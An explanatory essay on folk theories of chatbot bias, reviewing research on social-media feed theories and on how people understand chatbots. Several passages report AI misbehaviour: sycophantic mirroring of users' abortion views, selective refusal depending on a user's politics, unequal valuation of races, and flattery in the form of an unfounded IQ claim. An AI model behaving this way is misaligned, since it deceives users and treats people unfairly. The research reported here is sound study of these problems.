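# How users form folk theories of chatbot bias, and what they mean for calibrated trust

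## Folk theories, and what people mean when they call a chatbot biased

A folk theory is a lay person's informal, often partial explanation of how a system works and why it behaves as it does. In the 2010s, researchers who study how people use computers borrowed the term from anthropology and cognitive science to describe what users believed about the hidden sorting of their Facebook and Twitter feeds. People form similar theories about chatbots built on large language models, and many of these theories concern bias. Some users believe that the answers lean to one political side, or that somebody is using them to shape opinion.

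In early 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Twitter user complained that the chatbot had declined to write a poem about the positive attributes of Donald Trump and had then written one about Joe Biden. The post, which showed both replies, drew 29 million views, according to Semafor's *ChatGPT's creators can't figure out why it won't talk about Trump* (2023). Other people who tried similar prompts got refusals that gave different reasons. Guynn's *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023) describes one in which the chatbot said it would not produce "partisan, biased or political" content. In another, posted on OpenAI's user forum under the title *Political Bias in ChatGPT*, it said it would not glorify people involved in "divisive or harmful actions". The Fox News host Laura Ingraham showed viewers a third, in which it said it had no capacity for opinions about any specific person. The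 first and third reasons would also have ruled out the Biden poem.

A user looking at the two replies might explain them in any of these ways:

- OpenAI's staff wrote a rule against praising Trump.
- Nobody wrote a rule, but the staff are San Francisco liberals and it rubbed off.
- The chatbot learned from the internet, and the internet is rude about Trump.
- The people who graded its practice answers marked down anything inflammatory, and text about Trump often is.
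- It is propaganda, and somebody wants it to move votes.
- It was chance, or the phrasing. Ask again tomorrow.

People offered several of these theories in public. The Daily Beast reported Ingraham's fear that someone was manipulating ChatGPT into "simply another tool of the Left". Alexander Zubatov, a conservative commentator, thought someone had "their thumb on the scale". Semafor's reporter preferred the explanation about graders, and had heard that OpenAI never made a rule or did any training aimed at Trump. People inside the company could not say what had caused the refusal. Brookings' *The politics of AI* reports that a check in mid-April 2023 gave the same lopsided result, but that ChatGPT produced a Trump poem in early May. The change doesn't show which explanation is right, since OpenAI could have quietly dropped a rule or fixed an accident.

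### What a folk theory is, and what it is not

Every line in that list is a folk theory, though researchers do not fully agree on what the term means. In *The Algorithm and the User*, DeVito, Hancock and colleagues (2018) found four definitions in use. All four treat folk theories as informal knowledge, but they differ on how far a theory must identify causes. In *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018) stress that users care more about whether a theory is useful than about whether they could prove it. Someone who thinks ChatGPT leans left can discount its answers on abortion, and this may work well enough even if they are entirely wrong about the cause. Folk theories are also fragmentary. In *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, DeVito (2021) notes that one person can hold two contradictory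 theories in a fairly stable way and revise both as the system changes.

In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) uses "folk" to describe a way of explaining, not to insult anyone's education. Lin applies the word to researchers too when they reuse slogans such as "just autocomplete" as complete accounts of what these systems are.

A mental model is a structured picture of a system that lets its holder predict what the system will do if the input changes. It need not match how the system actually works. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, point out that nobody needs to know the refrigeration cycle to work the controls of a refrigerator. A person with a mental model of the poem refusal could predict how ChatGPT would respond to a request for a poem about George W. Bush or Trump's golf, or to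 the original request in Spanish. Someone who only believes "It's woke" could guess about the Bush poem but would have very little basis for predicting the other two responses. But folk theories also cover things that mental models usually don't, including the motives of the people who built the system, which were the subject of the angriest readings of the poem refusal.

An attitude is a leaning for or against something, and a person can hold one without having an explanation for it. Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is acting on its output.

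Rumours and conspiracy theories overlap with folk theories more. *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends* (DiFonzo and Bordia, 2007) defines a rumour as an unverified statement that circulates among people who are trying to make sense of an unclear or threatening situation. A rumour has to circulate, whereas a folk theory can be held by just one person. A rumour may also be true, like the one in the week after Hiroshima that the bomb's energy came from splitting small particles. A conspiracy theory explains an event as the work of a group acting in secret towards a shared goal. Everyday usage often implies that such a theory is also unlikely to be true, but philosophers have generally preferred a neutral definition, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories*. Watergate counts as a conspiracy theory under the neutral definition, but not under one that requires other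 explanations to be more probable. Whether or not Zubatov was right, his remark was a folk theory when he formed it and a rumour once others passed it on unverified. It is also a conspiracy theory if the "someone" is several people working in secret.

### Where an answer can pick up a skew

A chatbot's reply comes out of a process with several stages, and a lean can enter at any of them.

Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that only about 5.4% of documents in the datasets used at this stage engaged with politics. Across all the training datasets it examined, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by roughly three to one, though the ratio varied widely between datasets.

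A model fresh from this stage makes a poor assistant because it may follow "What is the capital of France?" with a question about the capital of Germany, as Timoneda (2026) explains in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*. Developers fix this with fine-tuning, further training that shapes how the model answers. They show the model prompts paired with good replies. Then human raters rank several candidate answers to each prompt, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. Someone has to decide which political questions have a right answer, which are matters of opinion, and how the model should respond to a user who disagrees. OpenAI publishes its rules as a "Model Spec" and Anthropic calls its own a "constitution", but raters also use their own judgment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a podcast quoted by Brookings that he was "most nervous about"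 the raters' bias. The data at this stage can also lean more heavily to one side. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* examined one fine-tuning set in which left-leaning documents made up 2.27% and right-leaning ones 0.36%, a ratio of about six to one.

Fine-tuning alters the same weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned) that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so Lin counts it as a misconception that fine-tuning only restrains a neutral model. Whether pretraining or fine-tuning matters more is unsettled. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) traces geopolitical bias to the later training, while *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds that the scoring models that stand in for human raters carry over values from pretraining. If both are right, the two stages can't be cleanly separated. *PoliticsBench* (2026)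 calls the understanding of where political bias comes from "limited".

The company then builds a product around the model. It adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, which can include directions for political questions. It may also add a filter that blocks some requests before they reach the model, or one that changes an answer before the user sees it. Many chatbots also search the web. The model receives the search results along with the question and uses both to write its answer, so one-sided results can tilt the answer even when the model has no lean on the subject.

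A chatbot's answer also depends on the user's wording and language. Timoneda cites a finding by Urman and Makhortykh that Google's chatbot refused to answer 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English. The same prompt can also give different answers by chance, because the model produces probabilities for the next token and the software draws from them. When Brookings repeatedly gave GPT-4 the statement that prosecutors should prosecute low-level offences such as shoplifting, the model sometimes replied "Support" and sometimes "Not support".

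Developers disclose only part of how they shape a chatbot's answers, so an outsider usually cannot tell which step produced a given answer. A written rule, a rater's dislike of angry text, and a filter triggered by a name can all lead to the same answer.

### Five complaints under one word

"Biased" covers at least five different things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

A chatbot has a political slant if its answers systematically lean towards one side. In April 2023 ChatGPT supported the statement that undocumented immigrants benefit American society and rejected its opposite, and Brookings found the same pattern on abortion, guns and taxes. But ChatGPT also answered "Not support" both to the claim that a universal basic income would be good policy and to the claim that it would be bad policy. A user who asked about only one of these two claims would have been sure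 that the chatbot had a view.

Bias can mean treating groups unequally, which need not follow party lines. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) show that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam, though it did offer criticism of particular laws and movements. They also made an open model, Qwen3-14B, choose between outcomes for people of different races. Its choices implied a substantially lower value for every non-white group than for white people, a disparity that a left-right score would miss.

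Selective refusal means that a system answers some people or topics and not others. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, in which the users differed only in the politics they revealed in small talk, and counted any answer that avoided taking a position as a refusal. On abortion, Anthropic's Claude took a position for strongly conservative users 35% of the time and for almost no one else, while Google's Gemma took one for no one, which may be unhelpful but is even-handed.

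Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. Raters tend to prefer agreeable answers, so models trained on their ratings learn to give them. In Timoneda's experiment, OpenAI's GPT mirrored the views of every kind of user on abortion. A liberal and a conservative would each have liked its answers, but if they had compared them, each might have concluded that the chatbot was lying to the other.

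A chatbot would be steering for commercial or owner interests if, for example, it favoured its maker's products or went easy on its owner. This complaint differs from others in who benefits, and it could apply even to answers that look perfectly balanced between left and right.

Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. Phan and colleagues score models on whether their rhetoric is even across paired political prompts and on whether they help the user. A model that hedges everything scores well on evenness and poorly on helpfulness. A model that adopts whatever framing each prompt invites gets the opposite scores, and its behavior is close to sycophancy.

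### When bias amounts to manipulation

Ingraham used the word "manipulated", but philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most proposals into three groups, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. One influential proposal defines it as influencing people in ways they are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Nagging and guilt trips fit that definition poorly because the target usually notices them.

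In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) break AI manipulation into incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to do whatever raises its reward during training. It has intent, in their sense, if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, whether or not it has a mind. They are most concerned with systems that learn to manipulate without their designers wanting it, such as a recommender that does better when it makes its users more predictable.

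Most of the dispute is about intent. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) worked with a draft law that prohibited manipulative techniques used "purposefully", and they value intent as a way to tell a systematic pattern from an accident. The philosopher Marcia Baron sets a lower bar for manipulation, which requires only that someone wants to get their way and is reckless about how. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) discusses whose intention could count when the influence comes from software. It might be the designer's or the user's, or the law might require only that the harm was foreseeable, as in negligence.

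Phan and colleagues drop the requirement of intent and apply "manipulation" to uneven caveats and uneven scrutiny, because each answer looks defensible alone and the pattern appears only in aggregate. They have a point, since users cannot correct for a bias that no single conversation reveals. But a finding of manipulation in this sense is not evidence that anyone planned it, and many people who see the word in a headline will assume someone did.

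Of the five complaints, concealed steering for the owner's benefit is manipulation on nearly any account (a labelled advertisement is not concealed). Sycophancy is harder to classify. Training rewards it and the user may not notice it, but perhaps nobody intended it. Still, a developer who knows about the problem and releases the model anyway starts to resemble Baron's reckless manipulator. Slant, unequal treatment and selective refusal are failures of fairness or accuracy. They become manipulation if somebody designed them to shift opinion, or under a definition that doesn't require intent.

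A user who calls a chatbot biased may be right that its answers are skewed but wrong about the cause and about whether anyone intended it. Such theories can lead to distrust that matches how a system actually behaves, which is roughly what researchers mean by calibration. But distrust can also spread from one bad screenshot to systems and tasks that have little in common with the one shown, and people who benefit from distrust can stir it up without any change in the software. Trust can be too high for equally poor reasons. Someone whose chatbot always agrees with them may never have had cause to form a theory of its bias.

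## How people explain social media feeds and recommenders

People can use a filtered system for years without forming any theory of the filter, because they do not know it exists. In the mid-2010s, many Facebook users did not know that an algorithm picked which of their friends' posts appeared in their News Feed, the page they saw when they logged in. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 users in and around Champaign, Illinois, chosen to roughly match the US population in gender, age, race and socioeconomic status. They asked each user whether a public post by an imaginary friend would show up in their feed. Twenty-five of the 40 had no idea that Facebook hid anything. When they missed a post, they thought they had scrolled too fast or had not logged in often enough.

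The researchers then used a tool called FeedVis to show participants what Facebook had left out. It put every recent post by a person's friends in one column and the posts that had reached the feed in another. Eleven of the 25 learned that they had misjudged particular friends. Seven had assumed that the missing friends never posted, a few thought that a friend had left Facebook, and some had decided that a friend was hiding posts from them because the two weren't close. These participants attributed the missing posts to their friends, so they had no reason to suspect that Facebook was filtering the feed.

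The other 15 participants already knew about the filter. Only three had learned of it from other people or the news. Twelve had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others, and seven had reasoned that nobody could read everything their friends posted, so something must be filtering the posts. Some gave more than one of these reasons. The 15 opened Facebook about 27 times a day on average, compared with seven for the other participants. All seven people who ran a Facebook page or group knew about the filter, because Facebook showed them how many users each post had reached. Years of membership and number of friends made no detectable difference. Eslami and colleagues conclude that people have to engage actively with a feed to discover that it has a filter. With 40 participants, the evidence is only suggestive, and awareness could also lead to engagement, since someone who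 knows about a filter has a reason to experiment with the settings.

Nineteen participants were unhappy or angry when they saw the posts the feed had hidden, especially those from close friends and family. Many calmed down once they saw how much of the hidden material was other people's birthday greetings, and by the end 21 had come to appreciate the filter. Of the 30 who answered a follow-up email two to six months later, 24 were at least as satisfied with the feed as before. Of the six who were less satisfied, one had stopped using Facebook and another no longer trusted the feed to deliver everything they wanted to know, which it had never done.

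Awareness has probably grown since then, though not evenly. All 25 Americans DeVito studied in 2019 knew that social media used an algorithm. But in a study of Norway's population, 41% of respondents said they had no awareness of algorithms, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

### Ten theories of one feed

While they looked at FeedVis, the participants guessed aloud at Facebook's rules. Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues (2016), in *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, sorted such guesses into ten folk theories. They found that people could form theories quickly when the interface had "seams", visible hints of what the automation is doing. An ordinary feed has few seams, because its designers want it to look like a plain list of news from friends. Quartz's *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious* gives all ten theories, and these six show the range:

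- Personal Engagement: the more you interact with a friend, the more of their posts you see.
- Global Popularity: a post that collects likes and comments reaches more people.
- Format: some kinds of post travel further. One user was sure that plain text beat photos and videos.
- Control Panel: the feed follows the user's own settings, such as having hidden the daily horoscope.
- Randomness: Facebook sends out perhaps a fifth of a friend's posts and picks them by chance.
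- Eye of Providence: Facebook sees everything and nobody can know how it decides. One man took his friends' "very liberal posts" as a sign that it had detected his own politics.

The researchers then set practical tasks, such as getting a cousin's posts to appear. Participants drew on only two of the ten theories, Personal Engagement and Control Panel, and eight of the 40 could think of nothing to try. Both theories involve something a user can do, and both are easy to check, at least roughly. For example, a user can like all of the cousin's posts for a fortnight and see what happens. The Eye of Providence theory can't be tested this way, because a user could explain either result as Facebook's deliberate choice. This theory is also the closest of the ten to the suspicion that a chatbot's owners are quietly steering opinion.

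A mistaken theory can be useful. Quartz describes a 1986 study in which Willett Kempton asked people how a home thermostat works. Some correctly saw it as a switch that turns the heating on and off to hold a temperature. Others saw it as a valve, like a tap, that lets out more heat the further they turn it, and in some cases these people used less energy. But mistaken theories of a feed can also do harm. Eslami and colleagues cite earlier research on Facebook users who blocked new mothers for posting too many baby pictures, although the pictures appeared so often because other users liked them.

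### How a theory forms and changes

Michael Ann DeVito has studied where folk theories come from in three projects, each with a different method. Together they describe a cycle in which a user notices something surprising, looks for information, combines it into a theory, acts on that theory and watches what happens.

The surprise usually comes from a broken expectation, such as hearing about a close friend's post that never appeared, but it can also come from a news story. In February 2016, BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter would stop showing tweets in order of time and let an algorithm arrange them. Users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. In *Algorithms ruin everything*, DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz (2017) analysed 102,827 of the users' tweets, classifying about 10,000 by hand and training software to classify the rest. By their account, the report was false and Twitter never made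 the change. Of the tweets they classified by hand, 68% were negative and fewer than 1% were positive. People were defending what they thought Twitter was for, such as following a football match or an earthquake as it happened.

Only 23% of these tweets contained a theory of what the algorithm would do, and about seven in ten of those theories were abstract. An abstract theory is that the algorithm is an outside force that will ruin things, or just that Twitter will turn into Facebook. Operational theories specify a criterion the algorithm would use to choose what to show, such as popularity, the user's presumed interests or Twitter's own priorities. More detailed theories tended to go with more specific complaints. People who called the change a cash grab and offered a theory usually said the algorithm would show whatever Twitter wanted users to see, so they explained its mechanism and Twitter's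 motive together.

The best evidence on the next step, the search for information, comes from 28 interviews that DeVito and colleagues published in 2018. The participants were 19 to 25 years old, lived around a university in the American Midwest, and talked about Facebook, Instagram or Twitter. Twenty-five of them used evidence from the platform itself. One had noticed a button for hiding similar content and concluded that content must matter to the ranking. An exchange student from Singapore saw no extra posts from American friends after moving, and ruled out location as a factor. Half of the participants combined such observations with information from outside the platform, mostly from friends, partners and the media. One woman had suspected since high school that likes and comments shaped her feed, and became sure when her boyfriend, who had read it on Reddit, told her so.

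People who relied on the platform alone all had above-average web skills for the group, and those who relied on outside sources alone were all below average. The less skilled users had learned mostly from friends and relatives who stepped in when something went wrong. Schellewald (2022), in *Theorizing stories about algorithms as a mechanism*, gives this kind of talk a larger role, arguing that the stories people tell each other about algorithms prompt them to puzzle over the hidden system again, which sustains shared ideas about it.

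DeVito and colleagues wrote each factor that a participant had mentioned on a card, then asked the participant to arrange the cards to show how the platform worked. Most produced a ranked list or a simple flowchart. They filled gaps with guesses, some of them about motives. One Instagram user reasoned that the company earned money from celebrities and influencers and would therefore put their posts at the top. Nothing on the screen had shown this, so the user was inferring what the software did from what the company would want. People who suspect a chatbot of political bias often reason in the same way.

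People act on their theories, and their actions change the evidence. In the follow-up to the 2015 study, ten participants said they had changed how they interacted with friends on Facebook in order to alter their feeds. Some liked fewer posts because a like now seemed to have consequences, while others liked more so that a friend would not disappear from their feed. Facebook ranks posts partly by such activity, so people who act on a theory change the data Facebook uses to rank their posts. Bucher (2016), who drew on tweets and interviews with 25 Facebook users, argues that people's ideas about the algorithm help to shape the algorithm itself. Someone who believes in Personal Engagement and likes only close friends' posts may soon have a feed full of those friends and take this as proof of the theory.

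Most people will revise a theory if someone gives them a reason to. The 2018 interviewers showed participants a second set of cards with factors that other users had mentioned, and made clear that these had no special authority. They judged 17 of the 28 theories malleable. One participant tripled the number of factors in their model, and another, who had stated their theory as fact, called it a guess when the interviewer pressed. Eight participants held rigid theories and ignored the new cards or gave them low priority. They tended to trust their own observations and build long inferences on them, without much influence from gossip, the press or other outside sources. If that holds more widely, users who feel they have seen for themselves how a system behaves will be the hardest to correct.

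A feed also changes without notice, so a theory that worked in May may fail in June. DeVito followed 25 LGBTQ+ people in the United States for seven weeks in the summer of 2019 and then interviewed each of them. The choice of group was deliberate. Someone who is out to friends but not to family needs to know who will see a post, and a wrong theory can cost them a good deal. The participants wrote journals, drew pictures of how their posts travelled and listed every change they could remember. DeVito sorted their thinking into four levels of complexity:

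- At the level of basic awareness, a person knows that software is doing something but not what. One participant drew it as "internet magic".
- Someone who thinks in terms of causal powers credits the software with a specific effect, such as choosing which posts friends see.
- With mechanistic fragments, the person has a list of factors that the software might weigh.
- With mechanistic ordering, the person arranges the factors into a sequence, often with explicit if-then rules.

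Every participant in DeVito's study noticed changes to buttons and layouts, and all but three noticed some change in how an algorithm behaved. But when asked specifically about changes to algorithms, participants gave examples that were slightly under half changes to visible features. One participant, whose posts were getting fewer reactions than five years earlier, wondered whether the algorithm had changed or friends were just logging in less, which users can't determine from their own accounts alone.

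People saw adapting to a platform change as work. Whether they updated their theory depended on their understanding and on whether they felt the change respected what DeVito calls the platform's spirit, meaning their own idea of what the platform is and what it is for. They tended to learn the new rules if it did, but might use the platform less or leave if the change seemed a betrayal.

### What people think the feed does to them

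Many folk theories are about what ranking does to people more than how it works. In *Folk theories of algorithms*, Ytre-Arne and Moe (2020) analysed open-ended answers from a representative 2019 survey that asked Norwegians about the good and bad consequences of algorithms in the media. They found five theories. People saw algorithms as confining, because they narrow what a person comes across; practical, because they save effort; reductive, because they reduce a person to a crude profile; intangible, because they are hard to notice or grasp; and exploitative, because companies use them to profit from people. Ytre-Arne and Moe thought "irritation" described the public mood better than "resignation", the term other scholars had used, and they saw a small chance that this irritation might one day turn into political action.

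Prenga and Horneber (2025), in *User Folk Theories of Instagram's Algorithm*, found all five again in interviews with 20 Instagram users of various ages and nationalities, and added three. Some users thought the algorithm was controllable, meaning that they could train it. Some thought it was representative, meaning that a person's feed reflects who they are, so you can learn about someone by looking at theirs. Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2022) had already described TikTok users who recognised parts of themselves in what the app showed them. Others thought the algorithm was influential, meaning that it shapes what people perceive, believe and do. The same person may believe that they control their own feed and that the algorithm influences everyone else.

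Belief in unequal treatment shows up most clearly in research on TikTok, whose main screen, the For You Page, is a recommender that picks videos mostly by predicting what the viewer will watch. In *Algorithmic folk theories and identity*, Karizat and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 American users, who believed that the algorithm actively suppressed content connected with certain groups, defined by race and ethnicity, body size and appearance, disability, class, LGBTQ identity, or political and social justice causes. The researchers named this belief the Identity Strainer Theory. Unlike most of the Facebook theories, it is a complaint that the algorithm treats some people unjustly because of who they are.

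The same feed can also look welcoming to the people who hold this complaint. In *For You, or For "You"?*, a study of 16 LGBTQ+ users, the For You Page supported people in exploring their identities and at other times violated those identities. In *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024), Ungless, Markl and Ross took the question to a larger group, 627 users in the United Kingdom, and found that a feeling of being censored was common among marginalised users. They also point to documents leaked to the German site Netzpolitik in 2019, according to which TikTok's moderators deliberately held back videos featuring people with disabilities, among others. So the suspicion had some basis, although the documents were about human moderators while the users mostly blamed the algorithm. (Disputes over "shadowbanning", in which a platform is said to hide a user's posts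 without telling them, often turn on the same distinction.)

### How far to trust the interviews

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small, non-random samples. Of the 40 people in the first Facebook study, 21 studied or worked at the University of Illinois. DeVito's 28 interviewees were in their late teens or early twenties, and the LGBTQ+ participants were chosen partly because they were more likely than most to notice problems. Such studies are good at showing that a theory exists and how someone came to hold it, but they cannot show how many people hold it. A figure like 62.5% of 40 people is therefore not an estimate for Facebook users as a whole.

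A more awkward problem is that an interview may create the theory it records. A person who has never wondered how Instagram works will still answer if a researcher asks, and will give a better answer after an hour with a stack of cards. FeedVis showed people evidence they could not have seen at home. DeVito and colleagues were careful to tell participants that there were no wrong answers and that the researchers did not know the right one. But their second set of cards introduced new ideas, and they judged whether a theory was malleable partly by how participants responded to those cards. Some of the flexibility they found may have reflected politeness, or theories that participants had formed only minutes earlier.

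The #RIPTwitter data offer a rough check on the interviews, because those users posted without being asked. Most of their tweets contained no theory, and most of the theories were vague, whereas people in interviews described elaborate systems with many parts. The tweets probably understate what people believe, since a tweet in 2016 was limited to 140 characters and an angry user has little reason to explain the mechanism. Most users' everyday theories likely fall between the two in detail, and closer to the tweets for people who have never had a problem with their feed.

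Larger studies avoid some of these problems. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, collected the metaphors that 3,375 people used for the Facebook feed and Twitter, then used statistics to group them into underlying theories, with two further samples of about 1,500 people each. Zarouali, Helberger and de Vreese (2021), in *Investigating Algorithmic Misconceptions in a Media Context*, surveyed a representative sample of 2,106 people in the Netherlands and found that misconceptions about algorithms were widespread. But it is easier to agree with a survey's ready-made statement than to come up with the idea oneself. There is also often no known correct answer against which to check beliefs about feed ranking. The 2015 paper says that Facebook used close to 100,000 factors, and the company did not publish how it weighed them. DeVito's 2021 study treats changes that users only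 imagined in the same way as real ones, which makes sense for explaining what people do but doesn't show how often they are right.

### From feeds to chatbots

The cycle of surprise, search, guesswork and revision should carry over to chatbots, because it doesn't depend on having a feed of posts. After the chatbot refused to write a poem about Trump, people compared screenshots and guessed at the rest from what they believed about the company. DeVito's levels also fit their explanations. A user who says "It's woke" attributes an effect to the system without explaining how it is produced. One who mentions training text, raters and filters knows fragments of the mechanism, and one who can also say in what order they act has reached mechanistic ordering.

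But a feed selects what other people have written, while a chatbot produces the words itself. When a feed shows an offensive post, users put much of the blame on the person who wrote it, and when it hides a post, they may blame a friend. A chatbot's answer has no such author, so users blame the system or its maker. This also makes it natural to ask what the chatbot "thinks", which few people would ask about the News Feed.

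Users also see different evidence of bias in feeds and chatbots. A feed's main fault is usually that it leaves posts out, which is why 25 people could miss the filtering until FeedVis showed them the hidden posts beside the visible ones. Chatbot users can see a refusal, and they can see that an answer is lopsided if they know enough about the subject, but they have no ready-made comparison. Facebook's filter worked on a stock of real posts, which the researchers could fetch. A chatbot's answer isn't cut down from a complete, unslanted one, so a user who wants a comparison has to make one by changing the question or trying another chatbot.

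Users can form a folk theory of a chatbot faster than one of a feed. Someone who wants to test whether liking a cousin's posts brings more of them must wait for the cousin to post. A chatbot user can swap "Biden" for "Trump" in a prompt and get a reply within seconds, and can also ask it for an explanation. A theory of a chatbot can therefore seem to be confirmed many more times in an evening than a theory of a feed could in a month.

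## How people explain chatbots

Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, analysed focus group discussions and found three ways in which laypeople form theories about chatbots. People interpret terms they have heard, such as "machine learning", use a chatbot and infer how it works from the answers they get, and compare it with familiar objects. These theories mostly concern where a chatbot gets its knowledge and how it produces an answer, what it is like, and what a user can expect from it. People then adapt how they use chatbots to fit their theories.

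The terms and comparisons people borrow to explain chatbots bring in extra assumptions. Someone who takes "machine learning" at face value may suppose that a chatbot learns from every conversation, and that other users therefore taught it its politics. An interviewee in *Where Information Comes From*, by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), called chatbots "nothing but a library". A library doesn't write its books, so a person who thinks of a chatbot this way will look for bias in its choice of sources and may not consider bias in how it writes its answers.

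### Where people think the answers come from

Focus groups can't show how common a belief is. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what a chatbot is actually doing when it answers a question. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, reanalysed the public dataset and reports these shares:

- It looks up the exact answer in a database: 45%.
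- It guesses which words should come next, using patterns it has learned: 28%.
- It follows a script of prewritten responses: 21%.
- A person in the background writes each answer: 6%.

Mishra counts word-guessing as the only correct explanation of how chatbots work. This is a little harsh on the largest group, since many chatbots now search the web before they reply, though they still write the reply themselves.

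Experience with chatbots made no difference here. Among regular users, 27% chose word-guessing and 44% chose the database. On Facebook, by contrast, the heaviest users were the ones who had noticed the filter. Noticing that a filter exists is easier than working out how a machine writes, and a chatbot that looked up its answers would feel much the same to use if the answers were good. Frequent users did better on a separate question about how AI learns to write. Overall, 39% of respondents correctly said that it reads huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers had written rules for it.

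People with different beliefs about how a chatbot works will explain a biased answer differently. If they think it looks things up, they will conclude that somebody filled the database badly or tampered with an entry. If they think it follows a script, they will see a refusal to praise Trump as a decision that a person made. The word-guessing account makes it much easier to see how an answer could be biased without anyone choosing it. These links are an inference, because Searchlight's question was not about bias. More than a quarter of respondents chose the script or the hidden writer, and on either view a person has approved every sentence. Mishra worries about the opposite error, that people who believe in the database will trust a chatbot too much because they think it retrieves verified facts. The same person could make both errors, since they might trust the database completely until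 it gives an answer they know to be wrong.

CNTI's interviews show how people apply such ideas to the news. The interviewees, in the United States and India, used chatbots at least weekly and followed current events. They shared their screens and talked through what they were doing. CNTI gives few numbers, because the interviews cannot show how common a behaviour is. Interviewees often said that a chatbot "knows" or "thinks" something, which CNTI considers inaccurate, though this is debatable. A more practical problem was that interviewees assumed the chatbot had read and understood the pages it linked to, so its summary would match them. Most looked over the names of the sources without opening any. One American said there was no need to check the sources because it was always possible to do so.

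Only one interviewee wondered how much each source had contributed to an answer. This person did not want 70% of it to come from Fox News rather than CNN, and thought the chatbot should balance the two evenly. In this fairly specific theory of bias, an answer's slant depends on the proportions of its sources. The theory leaves out the effects of later fine-tuning.

### Whether the chatbot has purposes of its own

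In Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions*, a September 2025 survey of US adults, 37% said their main AI assistant probably or definitely has intentions, 47% said it does not, and 16% were unsure. With 353 respondents and a margin of error of almost seven points, the survey can't firmly establish which view is more common. The question is also ambiguous, since a respondent might say yes while thinking of the company's intentions.

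The way other people describe chatbots can strengthen users' belief that chatbots have mental capacities. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge to watch one of three videos or none. The videos were each under five minutes long and had the same introduction, conclusion, narrator and graphics style. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit. The third presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired.

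The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, against 2.40 in the other groups. Ratings rose by about half a point for cognitive and emotional capacities, but not for bodily ones. The effect remained when the researchers excluded the five capacities mentioned in the video, so viewers were drawing conclusions beyond what it told them. Still, they rated emotional capacities at only 2.15 out of 7, which is far from believing that a chatbot has feelings. Although they attributed more mental capacities to chatbots, they trusted a model's outputs less than people who had seen the tool video, at 4.31 against 4.77.

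Nine months later Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and got the same effect on beliefs. They also measured reliance. For each of eight obscure factual questions, participants read a response from a fictitious system called Theta and then gave one of two possible answers. Half of Theta's responses were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. For example, Theta might tell a participant that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then add that diving there is completely banned. The researchers counted a participant as relying on Theta when the participant's answer matched Theta's.

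The choice of video made no detectable difference to overall reliance, which was between 74% and 77% in every group. Participants agreed with Theta less when it contradicted itself, accepting 85% of its consistent responses and 62% of its inconsistent ones. Those who had seen the machine video agreed with 57% of the inconsistent responses. Participants were not reliably less likely to agree with Theta when it was wrong, presumably because few of them knew the right answers. The result for the machine video is encouraging, but it comes from trivia questions with nothing at stake and a system that contradicted itself far more often than a real one would. Chen and colleagues did not ask about bias, but their evidence is relevant to it because only someone who thinks a chatbot can have intentions will suspect the chatbot itself, rather than its maker, of having an agenda.

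Expertise seems to affect this suspicion too. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarises a study by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro of how people react when ChatGPT gives a nonsensical reply. People with a computer science background or long experience of chatbots treated the reply as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had acted of its own accord, and some of their unease spread to AI in general.

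Flattery divides people in a similar way. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 chatbot users, all aged 18 to 29, eleven short scenarios. Each had two replies, one using a manipulative tactic and one answering plainly, and the researchers asked whether either felt manipulative or deceptive. In the flattery scenario, the chatbot guessed at the user's IQ and placed them in the top 1–2% without real evidence. Only 17 participants saw this as manipulation, whereas 31 did so when a chatbot included product recommendations in advice about lighting and sleep. These figures are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers asked people to look for manipulation and put an honest reply beside the manipulative one.

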